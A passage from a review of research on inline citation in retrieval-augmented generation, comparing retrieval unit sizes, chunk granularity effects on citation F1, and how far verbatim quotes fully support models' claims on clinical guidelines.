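Pinpointing evidence is difficult even when no search is needed. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, gave two small open models questions together with their source documents. Their framework, FullCite, requires a document identifier and a verbatim quote after every claim. They used three sets of questions:

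- ASQA has 580 general-knowledge questions, with 1.6 documents each on average.
- BioASQ has 678 biomedical questions, with five documents each.
- ExpertQA has 1,519 questions from 32 fields, with 3.25 documents each on average.

BioASQ already marks the sentences that contain the evidence. For the other two sets, GPT-5.4-mini marked them and the researchers reviewed the results. They discarded about 850 questions whose documents gave only background.

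Three versions of FullCite were compared. The first only prompts the model for quotes, without enforcing them. The constrained version restricts quotes to source text, as GopherCite does, and also enforces the citation format. The post-hoc version lets the model write freely, then replaces any inexact quote with the most similar text in the named document. In one case, it corrected the model's "culturally responsive" to the source's "culturally responsible", whereas the constrained version would have started again. The post-hoc version only corrects quotes the model has already given, so it is not post-hoc citation despite its name.

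Each cell in the table gives document F1, which compares the cited documents with the dataset's list, and then quote F1, which measures how much wording the quotes share with the marked evidence. The last row shows true post-hoc citation, applied to answers Gemma wrote.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 33.87 / 12.80 | 58.08 / 6.18 | 56.42 / 5.56 |
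| Qwen3-8B, constrained | 74.59 / 55.11 | 43.37 / 17.35 | 65.80 / 27.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-hoc alignment | 80.98 / 61.87 | 49.25 / 24.23 | 53.92 / 28.44 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompt only | 18.16 / 12.42 | 36.57 / 28.84 | 42.15 / 16.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B, constrained | 39.43 / 29.99 | 38.91 / 20.76 | 56.06 / 27.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B, post-hoc alignment | 53.17 / 41.80 | 43.37 / 20.90 | 44.18 / 30.13 |
| Answer first, then search | 93.74 / 75.07 | 47.36 / 16.83 | 82.50 / 32.70 |

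Quote F1 is lower than document F1 in every cell. On BioASQ, post-hoc alignment seems to improve Qwen's quotes at the expense of its document citations. Its quote F1 rose from 6.18 to 24.23, while its document F1 fell from 58.08 to 49.25. On the same questions, Gemma's document F1 rose and its quote F1 fell. On ASQA, both scores rose for both models. Quote F1 rose while document F1 fell in two of the six combinations of model and dataset, both with Qwen, so better quotes do not necessarily reduce document accuracy.

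The ASQA gains came with a much lower answer rate. When three retries failed, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents. This happened on 41.7% of ASQA questions with post-hoc alignment and 56.6% with the constraint, compared with 0.2% with the prompt alone. On BioASQ, it never happened on more than 5% of questions.

Quote F1 also gives little credit to good sentences outside the marked evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that the quotes were bad evidence. GPT-5.4 gave all the methods high average scores when it judged whether the quotes supported their claims. The document scores have their own weakness, since the models tended not to cite documents further down the prompt. On BioASQ, 81.8% of the citations from the prompt-only version pointed to the first two of the five documents.

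### Small units for searching

The best-known evidence for small retrieval units is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues, who divided English Wikipedia into 41 million passages, 114 million sentences and 257 million propositions. A proposition is a short statement of one fact that a model has rewritten to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the tower" with "the Leaning Tower of Pisa". Passages averaged 59 words, sentences 21 and propositions 11.

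They tested four retrievers on five sets of questions and measured how often the answer appeared in the top five passages:

| Retriever | Searching by passage | By sentence | By proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 34.3% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Contriever | 43.0% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| DPR | 57.3% | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| GTR | 65.2% | 66.7% | 68.0% |

Smaller units helped all four retrievers, but they helped DPR and GTR, which were trained on pairs of questions and passages, much less. The benefit was largest for questions about people and things that rarely appear in Wikipedia.

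These figures measure how often the system found the right passage, even when it searched by sentence or proposition. In those searches, it scored each passage by its best-matching sentence or proposition, then returned the passage. The experiment therefore shows that small units work well for finding the right passage, but it doesn't show how often the top sentence was the right one. A system that quotes also has to trace propositions back to the original words, because they are a model's paraphrases.

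A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage of propositions. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested finding a document in a collection separately from finding the relevant place within one long document. In collections, splitting text by length, sentence or paragraph worked better than having a language model split it, whether into propositions or other pieces. The test within documents used 3,000 questions about 100 literary works and a score that rewards ranking relevant pieces near the top. Propositions scored 0.47 and ordinary paragraphs 0.49. The best method scored 0.60 and used a language model to start a new piece wherever the topic changed. This test favors larger pieces because any overlap with the right paragraph counted as a hit, so a whole book treated as one piece would always count as a hit.

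They also tested a remedy for lost context, in which the embedding model processes the whole document before a program splits it into pieces. The embedding of "the tower" can then reflect an earlier mention of Pisa. This made it easier to find the right document but harder to find the right spot within it, possibly because the embeddings of pieces from the same document became more similar. That may be a problem for a citing system, which needs to find both the source and the sentence.

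### Large units for reading

Jiang, Ma and Chen (2024), in *LongRAG*, argued for much larger units. They grouped related Wikipedia articles into units of about 4,000 tokens, which reduced the number of units from 22 million to 600,000. The top result contained the answer for 71.69% of questions, up from 52.24% with ordinary passages.

Much of that gain comes from returning over 30 times as much text, and the advantage disappears when the amounts are similar. A hundred passages, about 12,000 tokens, contained the answer 89.92% of the time, while four large units, about 16,000 tokens, contained it 86.30% of the time. The stronger argument for large units comes from the answers models give after reading the results. On questions about scientific papers, answers scored 26.3 when the model received one whole paper and 22.6 when it received 100 short passages. Jiang and colleagues attribute such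 differences to passages that look relevant but lack the answer.

LongRAG reached the 71.69% by dividing each large unit into chunks of 512 tokens and ranking the unit by its best chunk. When Jiang and colleagues embedded each unit whole, using a different embedding model, the figure was 23.4%. With that same model and chunks of about 4,000 tokens, it was 54.2%, so much of the drop came from the length of the text being embedded.

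Evidence can also be too short for a model to find reliably in a long text. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, gave seven models evidence of different lengths hidden among about 20,000 tokens of related but useless text. For general-knowledge questions, the evidence was one sentence, a paragraph, or that paragraph with up to four more on each side. For biomedical questions, it was a one-sentence answer, that answer with a database query, or the answer and query with the rows the query returned. All seven models did better with longer evidence. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 48% of the time with the shortest version, 62% with the middle one and 73% with the longest. GPT-4o rose from 77% with the shortest to 98% with the longest. Without the useless text, both models scored at least 96% with either of these versions, so the shortest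 contained enough information to answer the questions.

Position also mattered more for short evidence. Gemini's accuracy fell from 94% when the short version came first to 33% when it came near the end. With the long version, it fell from 84% to 65%.

The long and short versions of the evidence also differed in ways other than length. In the biomedical example that Bianchi and colleagues print, the long version gives the answer three times, which would make it easier to find at any length. They also acknowledge that the longer evidence made up a larger share of the prompt. Position mattered less for the general-knowledge questions, where the units most resemble those of a citing system. Newer models may also have less trouble. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found simple facts accurately anywhere in its input, even when the input was near the maximum length,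 but the test did not compare lengths of evidence.

These three older studies seem to disagree mainly because they changed the unit at different stages:

| Study | What varied | What counted as success | Better unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | The pieces that the retriever compared with the question | The answer was in a returned passage | Small |
| Jiang and colleagues | The pieces that the retriever returned | The answer was in the returned text, and the model gave it | Large |
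| Bianchi and colleagues | The evidence in a prompt, with no search | The model gave the right answer | Large |

Smaller pieces of text are easier to match to a question than larger ones, but harder for a model to use. None of the three studies measured whether a model could then point to the right sentence.

### Searching small and reading large

Many systems therefore use both sizes. A program cuts each document into small pieces and records which larger piece contains each one. The retriever searches the small pieces, and the model receives the larger piece around the best match. Developers call this small-to-large or parent-document retrieval. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) searches 128-token pieces and returns 256-token pieces. LongRAG works the same way on a larger scale.

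Larger pieces help most when the model receives few results. *Evidence Units* (2026) compared fragments, such as a caption without its table, with pieces that kept the table, caption and explanation together. The complete pieces were 4.7 times as long as the fragments. The top complete piece alone was enough to answer 51.1% of questions, compared with 15.0% for the top fragment. With five results, the gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 7.

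In small-to-large retrieval, the retriever chooses a small piece of text because it resembles the question, but the model may base its claim on another sentence in the larger piece around it. If the system cites the small piece, it may cite the wrong words. It has to choose the sentence after the model has written the claim, as Zhang and colleagues' pipeline does when it goes from chunks to sentences.

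The best chunk size also depends on the question. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) compared chunks of 64 to 2,048 tokens. Questions about specific facts did best with 128 tokens, and research questions with 2,048. These differences canceled out when the study pooled all the questions, so average performance was almost the same across sizes.

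Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mix-of-Granularity*, built a system that chooses the size for each question. It stores a collection in five chunk sizes, each twice as long as the one before, and works as follows:

1. A small network, the router, reads the question and gives each size a weight.
2. The retriever finds the best-matching chunks at every size.
3. Each of the smallest chunks collects the scores of all the matching chunks that contain it, multiplied by the weights.
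4. The system picks the smallest chunk with the highest total and returns the chunk around it at the size with the greatest weight.

Suppose the router gives the smallest size a weight of 0.2 and the third size 0.7. Chunk A scores 10, and the third-size chunk around it scores 12, so A's total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.4. Chunk B scores 14, but no larger chunk around it matches, so its total is 0.2 × 14 = 2.8. The system picks A and returns the third-size chunk that contains it. It cannot compare raw scores across sizes, because longer chunks tend to score higher whether or not they are more relevant.

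To train the router, Zhong and colleagues checked which chunk size produced the text most similar to the known evidence or, where a dataset had none, to the question and its answer. They then tested five language models on multiple-choice medical questions, and all five had higher average accuracy than with a single chunk size, by between 1 and 7 percentage points. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 66.5%, but it scored 63.9% with no retrieval, so much of the gain came from undoing harm that the single-size search had caused. Storing the five sizes took 2.7 times the space of the original collection.

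Changing the chunk size cannot bring together facts from distant parts of a collection. Zhong and colleagues linked similar sentences across documents, so a larger unit contained more linked sentences instead of more neighboring text. On a collection of medical textbooks, this changed average accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

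## How citation scores change with the size of the unit

Even when the right documents were already in the prompt, models in the FullCite tests often quoted the wrong words. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested whether one possible reason is the size of the pieces a model has to choose from. They gave models the same documents divided into larger or smaller numbered pieces and compared the citations. The paper's headline figures have changed since it first appeared in April 2026. In the latest version, the best unit gave a citation F1 between 2% and 97% higher than the finest unit, with a median of 40%. However, much of this gain comes from how the score counts pieces, and the evidence that larger units support claims better is weaker.

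### One document, six sizes of chunk

A program cut each document into chunks of *k* consecutive sentences, where *k* was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and numbered the chunks. The model received a question and the complete document, then wrote its answer as a series of statements, each followed by chunk numbers, given singly or as a range. The prompt was otherwise the same at every size. It always contained the evidence, so retrieval errors could not affect the results.

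The 585 questions are the English part of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for LongCite. They come from four sets:

- HotpotQA has 200 questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- GovReport has 200 requests to summarize a government report.
- MultiFieldQA has 150 factual questions about single documents from various professional fields.
- LongBench-Chat has questions from real users, and only 35 of them are in English.

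The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, all open models from 2024 and 2025. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Together they wrote 60,976 statements.

A support judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored each statement with Zhang and colleagues' grading prompts, so partial support again earned half a point of recall. The researchers calculated F1 for each statement and averaged the scores, giving each of the four sets equal weight. They also labeled 200 statements without knowing the chunk size, and the judge's F1 matched theirs for 81% of them. Recall matched for 86% of statements with chunks of one or two sentences but 79% with chunks of 16 or 32, so the judge was somewhat less reliable with long chunks.

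**Equal volume.** Larger chunks usually bring a larger citation volume, so the researchers measured the volume for each statement *S* as

V(S) = number of cited chunks × *k*

and sorted the statements into ranges of 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 cited sentences. They compared chunk sizes only within a range. For Llama 70B in the 16–31 range, the average volume was 19.1 sentences with two-sentence chunks, 19.0 with four-sentence chunks and 18.2 with eight-sentence chunks. The comparison left out statements with no citation, with a single cited sentence, or with 64 or more, which left 47,297.

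*SelfCite* (2025) controls how much the model cites during training instead. The method trains a model on pairs of responses, one with better citations than the other. If the better response usually cited more sentences, the model could simply learn to cite more. To prevent this, a program changes the worse response, adding citations to nearby sentences or removing citations, until both responses cite the same number of sentences. The model's citations were significantly better with this step.

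### Larger chunks scored higher

The table shows citation F1 with the finest unit available in each range and with the best unit. The number in brackets is the best unit's size in sentences.

| Sentences cited | Finest unit | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 | 0.461 → 0.564 (4) | 0.563 → 0.725 (4) | 0.507 → 0.687 (4) | 0.508 → 0.751 (4) |
| 8–15 | 1 | 0.375 → 0.625 (4) | 0.451 → 0.686 (8) | 0.372 → 0.667 (8) | 0.497 → 0.756 (8) |
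| 16–31 | 2 | 0.536 → 0.548 (8) | 0.551 → 0.738 (16) | 0.398 → 0.677 (4) | 0.393 → 0.773 (8) |
| 32–63 | 4 | 0.448 → 0.636 (16) | 0.612 → 0.849 (8) | 0.495 → 0.688 (32) | 0.718 → 0.751 (16) |

In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the unit with the best score was larger than the finest one. It was four or eight sentences in 12 combinations and 16 or 32 in the other four. For Llama 70B at 8 to 15 cited sentences, F1 rose from 0.372 with single sentences to 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks, even though statements cited slightly more text with single sentences (9.8 sentences on average, against 8.0).

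Only the first two rows compare larger units with single sentences, and their gains range from 22% to 80%. Models rarely cite 16 or more separate sentences for one claim, so the third row starts from two-sentence units and the last from four-sentence units, which are already short paragraphs.

The researchers put the probability of 16 such results in a row by chance at 0.00003. That figure assumes that the best result is as likely to come from the finest unit as from any of the larger ones combined. But each range had three or four sizes, so a larger unit would come out best two-thirds or three-quarters of the time if size made no difference. The probability of all 16 results would then be about 0.006. That is still low, but the results aren't independent because they share the same questions. The individual comparisons are also uncertain. For Llama 70B at 8 to 15 sentences, the 95% confidence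 interval is 0.18 to 0.55 for single sentences and 0.47 to 0.88 for eight-sentence chunks.

Over all statements, switching from single sentences to each model's best unit raised citation F1 by 18% to 59% but barely changed answer correctness. The changes in correctness ranged from a 2.3% loss for Llama 8B to a 4.4% gain for GPT-OSS 120B. Developers who use larger units therefore need not expect worse answers. In the range of 16 to 31 cited sentences, however, three of the models scored 14% to 22% lower on correctness with the best citation unit than with two-sentence chunks. The researchers give these figures little weight, because an answer has one correctness score but can have statements in several such ranges.

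The overall figures don't control for the amount of text, and the best units in them are larger: eight sentences for Llama 8B, 16 for GPT-OSS 120B, and 32 for the other two models. We would expect this if larger units also help by bringing in more text.

### Models change places

The choice of unit can change which model scores highest. At 16 to 31 cited sentences, with two-sentence chunks, Llama 8B scored 0.536, ahead of Llama 70B at 0.398 and GPT-OSS 120B at 0.393. With four-sentence chunks, Llama 8B scored 0.55, behind Llama 70B at 0.68 and GPT-OSS 120B at 0.69.

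The researchers conclude that small units lower large models' scores most, because the best unit improved Llama 8B's score by only 2%, Llama 70B's by 70% and GPT-OSS 120B's by 97%. Much of this difference comes from the 35 LongBench-Chat questions, which count for a quarter of the average. On those questions, Llama 8B's F1 fell from 0.545 with two-sentence chunks to 0.194 with four-sentence chunks, against the trend everywhere else. Without them, the three gains are 25%, 52% and 68%. The models still change places in the ranking, but Llama 8B's lead with two-sentence chunks shrinks from about 0.14 to about 0.05.

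The other volume ranges give mixed support. At 4 to 7 sentences, the gain rises steadily with model size, from 22% to 48%. At 8 to 15, the gain has no clear relation to model size, and at 32 to 63, the largest model gains least, at 5%.

### The best unit depends on the task

The table gives Llama 70B's citation F1 on each set of questions at 16 to 31 cited sentences.

| Question set | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 8 sentences | 16 sentences |
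|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.315 | **0.602** | 0.565 | 0.459 |
| LongBench-Chat | 0.129 | **0.485** | 0.482 | 0.443 |
| GovReport | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.879 | **0.901** |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.494 | 0.795 | 0.775 | **0.821** |

Summaries scored highest with large chunks, probably because a summary sentence often condenses a long passage of a report. HotpotQA scored highest with four-sentence chunks. Its answers combine facts from different articles, which seldom fall within the same block of 16 consecutive sentences. Larger units were not always better, even by the study's own scoring. When Llama 70B cited only 4 to 7 sentences on HotpotQA, single sentences scored 0.524 and one chunk of four scored 0.516.

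The researchers found the best units in these tables only after scoring every size. They therefore treat these results as an upper bound, and a developer who has to choose a unit in advance may gain less.

### The score counts pieces, not words

For the precision score, a cited piece of any size counts as relevant if it contains some key information from the claim. An irrelevant sentence therefore lowers the score when the model cites it on its own, but not when it is in a chunk with a relevant sentence.

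Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences for a claim. The second, third and sixth are relevant, and together they fully support the claim. The table shows the score for these eight sentences at different chunk sizes.

| Chunk size | Chunks cited | Relevant chunks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 sentences | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
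| 4 sentences | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

F1 rises steeply and levels off at four sentences, even though the model, the evidence and the text the reader sees are the same in every row. This resembles the pattern in the study.

Controlling for volume does not remove this effect and in one respect strengthens it, because the largest chunk that fits in a range can appear there only once. In the 8–15 sentence range, for example, a citation with eight-sentence chunks can contain only one, since two would make 16 sentences. Its precision is therefore either 1 or 0, and its F1 is 1 if the chunk fully supports the claim and 0.67 if it supports part of it. With single sentences in the same range, a fully supported claim gets an F1 of about 0.37 if fewer than a quarter of the cited sentences are relevant. The largest chunk that fits in the range scored best in 9 of the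 16 combinations.

The benchmark's original scoring favors single sentences more than the formula in the Johns Hopkins study does. Zhang and colleagues count a range such as [6-8] as one citation, whereas the Johns Hopkins formula counts each sentence in it. Under the original rule, the eight sentences in the example would score 1 if the model cited them as one range. Zhang and colleagues also found that GLM-4, when it read whole documents and cited as it wrote, scored higher with sentences than with 128-token chunks, which hold about three or four sentences. This is the opposite of the Johns Hopkins result but doesn't negate it, because Zhang and colleagues did not control for volume and their chunks often cut sentences in half. Still, the finding reverses with the scoring rule and the way the text is cut, so it is hard to treat as a fixed property of models.

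Another way to score precision is to penalize long quotes. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), which presents a method for citing text and images in long documents, compares each quote with a stretch of text marked as evidence. Precision falls if the quote is longer than the evidence, and recall falls if it is shorter. A simple version would divide the length of the evidence by the length of the quote, which would give about 3/8 in every row of the example above, however the text was divided. But this method requires someone to mark the evidence first, whereas the Johns Hopkins study relied on a judge's verdicts.

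Those verdicts are also lenient, since a passage can be relevant to a claim but too weak to support it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* that four model judges given an ordinary support prompt failed to rate a fair claim above an exaggerated version of it 47.2% of the time.

### Whether the cited text supports the claim

The researchers acknowledge that their precision score favors large chunks and give two replies. The first is that a model able to pick out the right sentences would cite only those, so a model's low precision when citing single sentences reflects a real weakness. This is true of a model that cites eight sentences of which five are useless, but a model that cites the same eight as one chunk gives the reader the same five, and the score doesn't count them.

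Their second reply is stronger. Dividing the same cited text differently doesn't change recall, because the judge reads it all together. If larger chunks only benefited from lenient counting, recall would not change in any regular way. But in 15 of the 16 combinations, recall peaked and then fell at the largest sizes. Very large units therefore reduce recall, and F1 is best at middle sizes partly because precision rises while recall falls.

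This explains why F1 stops rising at large sizes, but not why it rises from one sentence to a paragraph, which is the result that matters for choosing between sentence and passage citations. If single sentences gave a claim too little context, recall should rise between those two sizes. The table shows the chunk size with the highest recall, then the one with the highest F1.

| Sentences cited | Finest unit | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
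|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| 8–15 | 1 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 8 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
| 16–31 | 2 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 16 | 4 / 4 | 8 / 8 |
| 32–63 | 4 | 8 / 16 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 32 | 4 / 16 |

In 7 of the 16 combinations, recall was highest with the finest unit. Larger chunks supported the claims less fully in these cases, but F1 still rose, so essentially all of the gain came from precision. In five others, recall rose at first, then fell while F1 kept rising. The 70B result at 8 to 15 sentences, which rose from 0.372 to 0.667, is in this group. Its recall peaked at two sentences and its F1 at eight. Recall and F1 peaked at the same size in only the remaining four combinations, which suggests that the best unit also gave better support there.

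When 15 or fewer sentences were cited, recall peaked with units of one or two sentences in seven of the eight combinations. When more were cited, it peaked with units of four or eight sentences in six of the eight. This is some evidence that paragraphs help the model assemble complete support for claims that rest on a lot of text. For claims that rest on less, small units did as well or better, and the gain in F1 seems to come mostly from the counting rule.

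This conflicts with part of the researchers' explanation, in which they suggest that splitting text into sentences separates facts that belong together. In their example, one sentence introduces Alberic III, a person in the source, and the following sentences give the relationship the claim depends on. With sentence-sized chunks, the model cites only the first sentence, which doesn't support the claim, while a chunk containing the whole paragraph does. Such failures do happen, as the pronoun in the Harrison example showed, but they would lower recall. If they were the main reason single sentences scored low, recall would not have been highest with single sentences for three of the four models at 4 to 7 cited sentences.

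A flaw in this comparison gave single sentences a small advantage: the statements citing them tended to cite slightly more text within each range. But small units also have a real benefit, because they let a model choose evidence from several places, while the sentences in a chunk must be adjacent.

### The same volume but different claims

Comparing equal volumes also means comparing different claims. If a simple claim needs only one sentence as evidence, a model citing eight-sentence chunks still has to cite eight sentences, so the claim falls in the 8–15 range. A model citing single sentences can cite just the one it needs, and the claim is then left out of the comparison. With single-sentence citations, the 8–15 range includes only claims for which the model picked at least eight sentences. These may be unusually difficult claims, or cases where the model cited sentences indiscriminately.

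This seems to matter, because the number of statements varies widely with chunk size. For Llama 70B, the 8–15 range has 339 statements with single-sentence chunks and 1,077 with eight-sentence chunks. The researchers reply that they measure how good citations are when they occur, not how often models produce them. That is a reasonable description of the measurement, but it leaves open how much of the difference in F1 is due to the unit and how much to the claims. If the claims cited with single sentences were harder, their high recall at low volumes is more notable.

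The overall figures avoid this problem because they include every statement, but then the volumes differ. A cleaner test would have a model cite the same claims in one finished answer at each unit size. The researchers recommend testing post-hoc citation for a related reason. The models in their study wrote and cited at the same time, so changing the unit could also change what they wrote. The results therefore can't separate difficulty in reasoning from difficulty in choosing the right numbers.

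The four models also had no special training in sentence citation. The researchers call the weakness of single sentences "a property of the model rather than of the citation standard", but training can change a model. Zhang and colleagues more than tripled the citation F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the Johns Hopkins study, by training it on answers with sentence citations. The scores from the two studies are not comparable, but a gain that large suggests that training could also change which unit works best for a model.

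The tests were only in English, and every prompt included the full document containing the evidence. In a system that first searches for evidence, the size of the unit may also affect which evidence reaches the model, and the study does not estimate the combined effect.

The researchers also did not measure how long people take to check a citation, although faster checking is the main argument for small units. Their own impression from labeling the 200 statements was that chunks of one or two sentences often lacked the necessary context, chunks of 16 or more were tiring to read, and chunks of four to eight were the most comfortable.

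## What a short quote leaves unsupported

A quote can match its source word for word and still support only part of the claim beside it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims about clinical guidelines, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the missing evidence was in text the model had already read, so more or longer quotes could have supplied it. Other claims can't be supported by any short quote.

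### Claims that resist quotation

A short quote can leave a negative claim unsupported. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher." A quote can show what one president did for a living, but supporting this claim requires the occupations of all of them, and the reader has to know that the list is complete.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models notice when a list is incomplete. One question was whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A list of titles without that phrase justifies a "no" if it is the index of the whole conference, but not if it is the top 20 search results or the index of the main track. A citation would therefore need to include both the list and the words that show what it covers. Without special instructions, three small models answered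 "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the list did not justify it. Explicit rules and step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 12% and 28%. But when the models had to infer from the type of source that a list was partial, they still got fewer than a quarter of those cases right.

Sometimes no source says that a false claim is false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. If no page says that Red Bull can't make wings grow, there is nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer, and a system that must quote will tend to give the false one.

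**Statistics over many documents.** Menick and colleagues' other example is the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". To support it, someone would have to check every article, and in most of them the evidence would be the absence of the word. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst counting the companies that took in more cash from financing than from operations. For 50 companies, the count depends on 100 figures from 50 reports. A system that retrieved chunks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered 56% of such questions correctly on the smallest collections and 1% on the largest, where it sometimes retrieved fewer chunks than there were documents. A better model might get the number right, but it would still have no short passage to cite. Even a plain list can need a lot of evidence, since a question with a single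 condition in the benchmark from *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) can have 20 correct items, each needing its own.

**Conclusions from several sources.** Suppose one catalog entry gives the first edition of a book as 300 pages and another gives the second edition as 340. Neither entry states that the second edition is 40 pages longer, so a support judge has to read the two quotes together to check that claim. The judging rules in *CompareDR* (2026) allow joint evidence but don't let the judge fill in missing premises. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes two cases in which a model judge reached the right verdict on a claim that two passages jointly supported, but marked each passage as only partial support. A program that requires one fully supporting passage would have rejected both claims.

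In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) built a summarizer that can record several sources for one fact. It splits documents into short claims, ties each to a quote, and merges equivalent claims from different documents. On facts with evidence in at least two documents, this raised recall of the known evidence from 38% to 64% without citing more sources overall. Merging works when several documents state the same fact, but it can't supply the reasoning that connects different facts, such as the subtraction in the book example.

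**Subjects named elsewhere.** A quote may refer to its subject only by a pronoun, like the "His" in the Harrison example. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite such sentences from fact-checking articles. In their example, "He took office in 2019" becomes "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". The rewritten sentences scored up to 30% higher on a search measure that rewards ranking the right sentence near the top. However, they are no longer quotes, and the rewrite in this example adds the month as well as the name.

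*A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (2023) requires systems to mark the words they add or change for readers, following the usual conventions for editing quotations. Even when edits are marked, the right amount of context depends on the reader. Annotators in *Decontextualization* (2021) disagreed about what to add to some sentences, and occasionally about whether a sentence could stand alone.

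### The clinical test

Zhang and colleagues (not the LongCite team) used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, covering the prevention of heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient.

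DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the relevant sections for each question in advance, and all fourteen models received the same sections. In a separate test of this method, its choices included the section the question was based on about 92% of the time. The models were prompted to answer in two or three short sentences, follow each claim with a section identifier and a short verbatim quote, and leave out anything they could not back with a quote.

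The scoring works as a funnel:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences, and a model picks out those that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. The program looks for a citation after each claim. A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. The program checks whether the quote occurs in the named section.
4. A support judge reads the question, the claim and its genuine quotes, and decides whether the quotes support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

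The program accepted three kinds of match. An exact match has the same characters as the source. A normalized match can differ in capitalization, spacing and the style of dashes and quotation marks, and can omit the guideline's reference markers, bullets and table markup. An elided match replaces words in the middle with an ellipsis, and the remaining fragments must occur in the source in the same order.

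In quotes with ellipses, the program ignored fragments shorter than ten characters and required at least two longer ones, so a short invented word between two ellipses could have passed. This can hardly have affected the results, since such quotes made up at most 0.3% of the citations from 11 of the 14 models. The allowance for formatting mattered more. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes were exact, and another 23.9% passed after the program normalized the formatting.

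The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column adds the claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims | Cited | With a verbatim quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
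| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and cited a source for 645 of them, always with a genuine quote. The quotes fully supported 244 claims (37.1% of all 658), partly supported 399 and did not support the other 2.

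Zhang and colleagues then took the 345 partly supported claims whose quotes left out a point and had DeepSeek V4 Flash search for the missing evidence in the sections the model had read. It found passages for 316 of them, which raises the total to (244 + 316) / 658 = 85.1%. The program confirmed that the passages were genuine, but the support judge did not assess them, so the figure depends on DeepSeek having correctly identified passages that complete the evidence.

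GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, had more than twice the supported share of Claude Opus 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share of the three because it left a quarter of its claims uncited and 31% of its quotes failed the check. When it did attach a genuine quote, the evidence fully supported the claim 44.1% of the time, slightly more often than for Claude Opus 5 (37.8%). A developer using Haiku would first need to fix its quoting, whereas Opus already quotes accurately but quotes too little. Haiku's figures also cover fewer than half of its sentences, partly because it often wrote the quoted evidence into the answer itself, leaving fragments that the filter did not count as claims.

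### What the quotes left out

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should receive counseling about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. Its quote covered the counseling, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, and it was by far the most common of their four failure types. Across all fourteen models, the quotes gave partial or no support to 3,145 claims, which divide as follows:

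- **Unsupported addition (87%).** The claim contains a point that the quote doesn't mention.
- **Inflated strength (9%).** The quote says that clinicians may consider a treatment, and the claim says that they should use it.
- **Inflated scope (4%).** The quote applies to patients with diabetes, and the claim applies to everyone.
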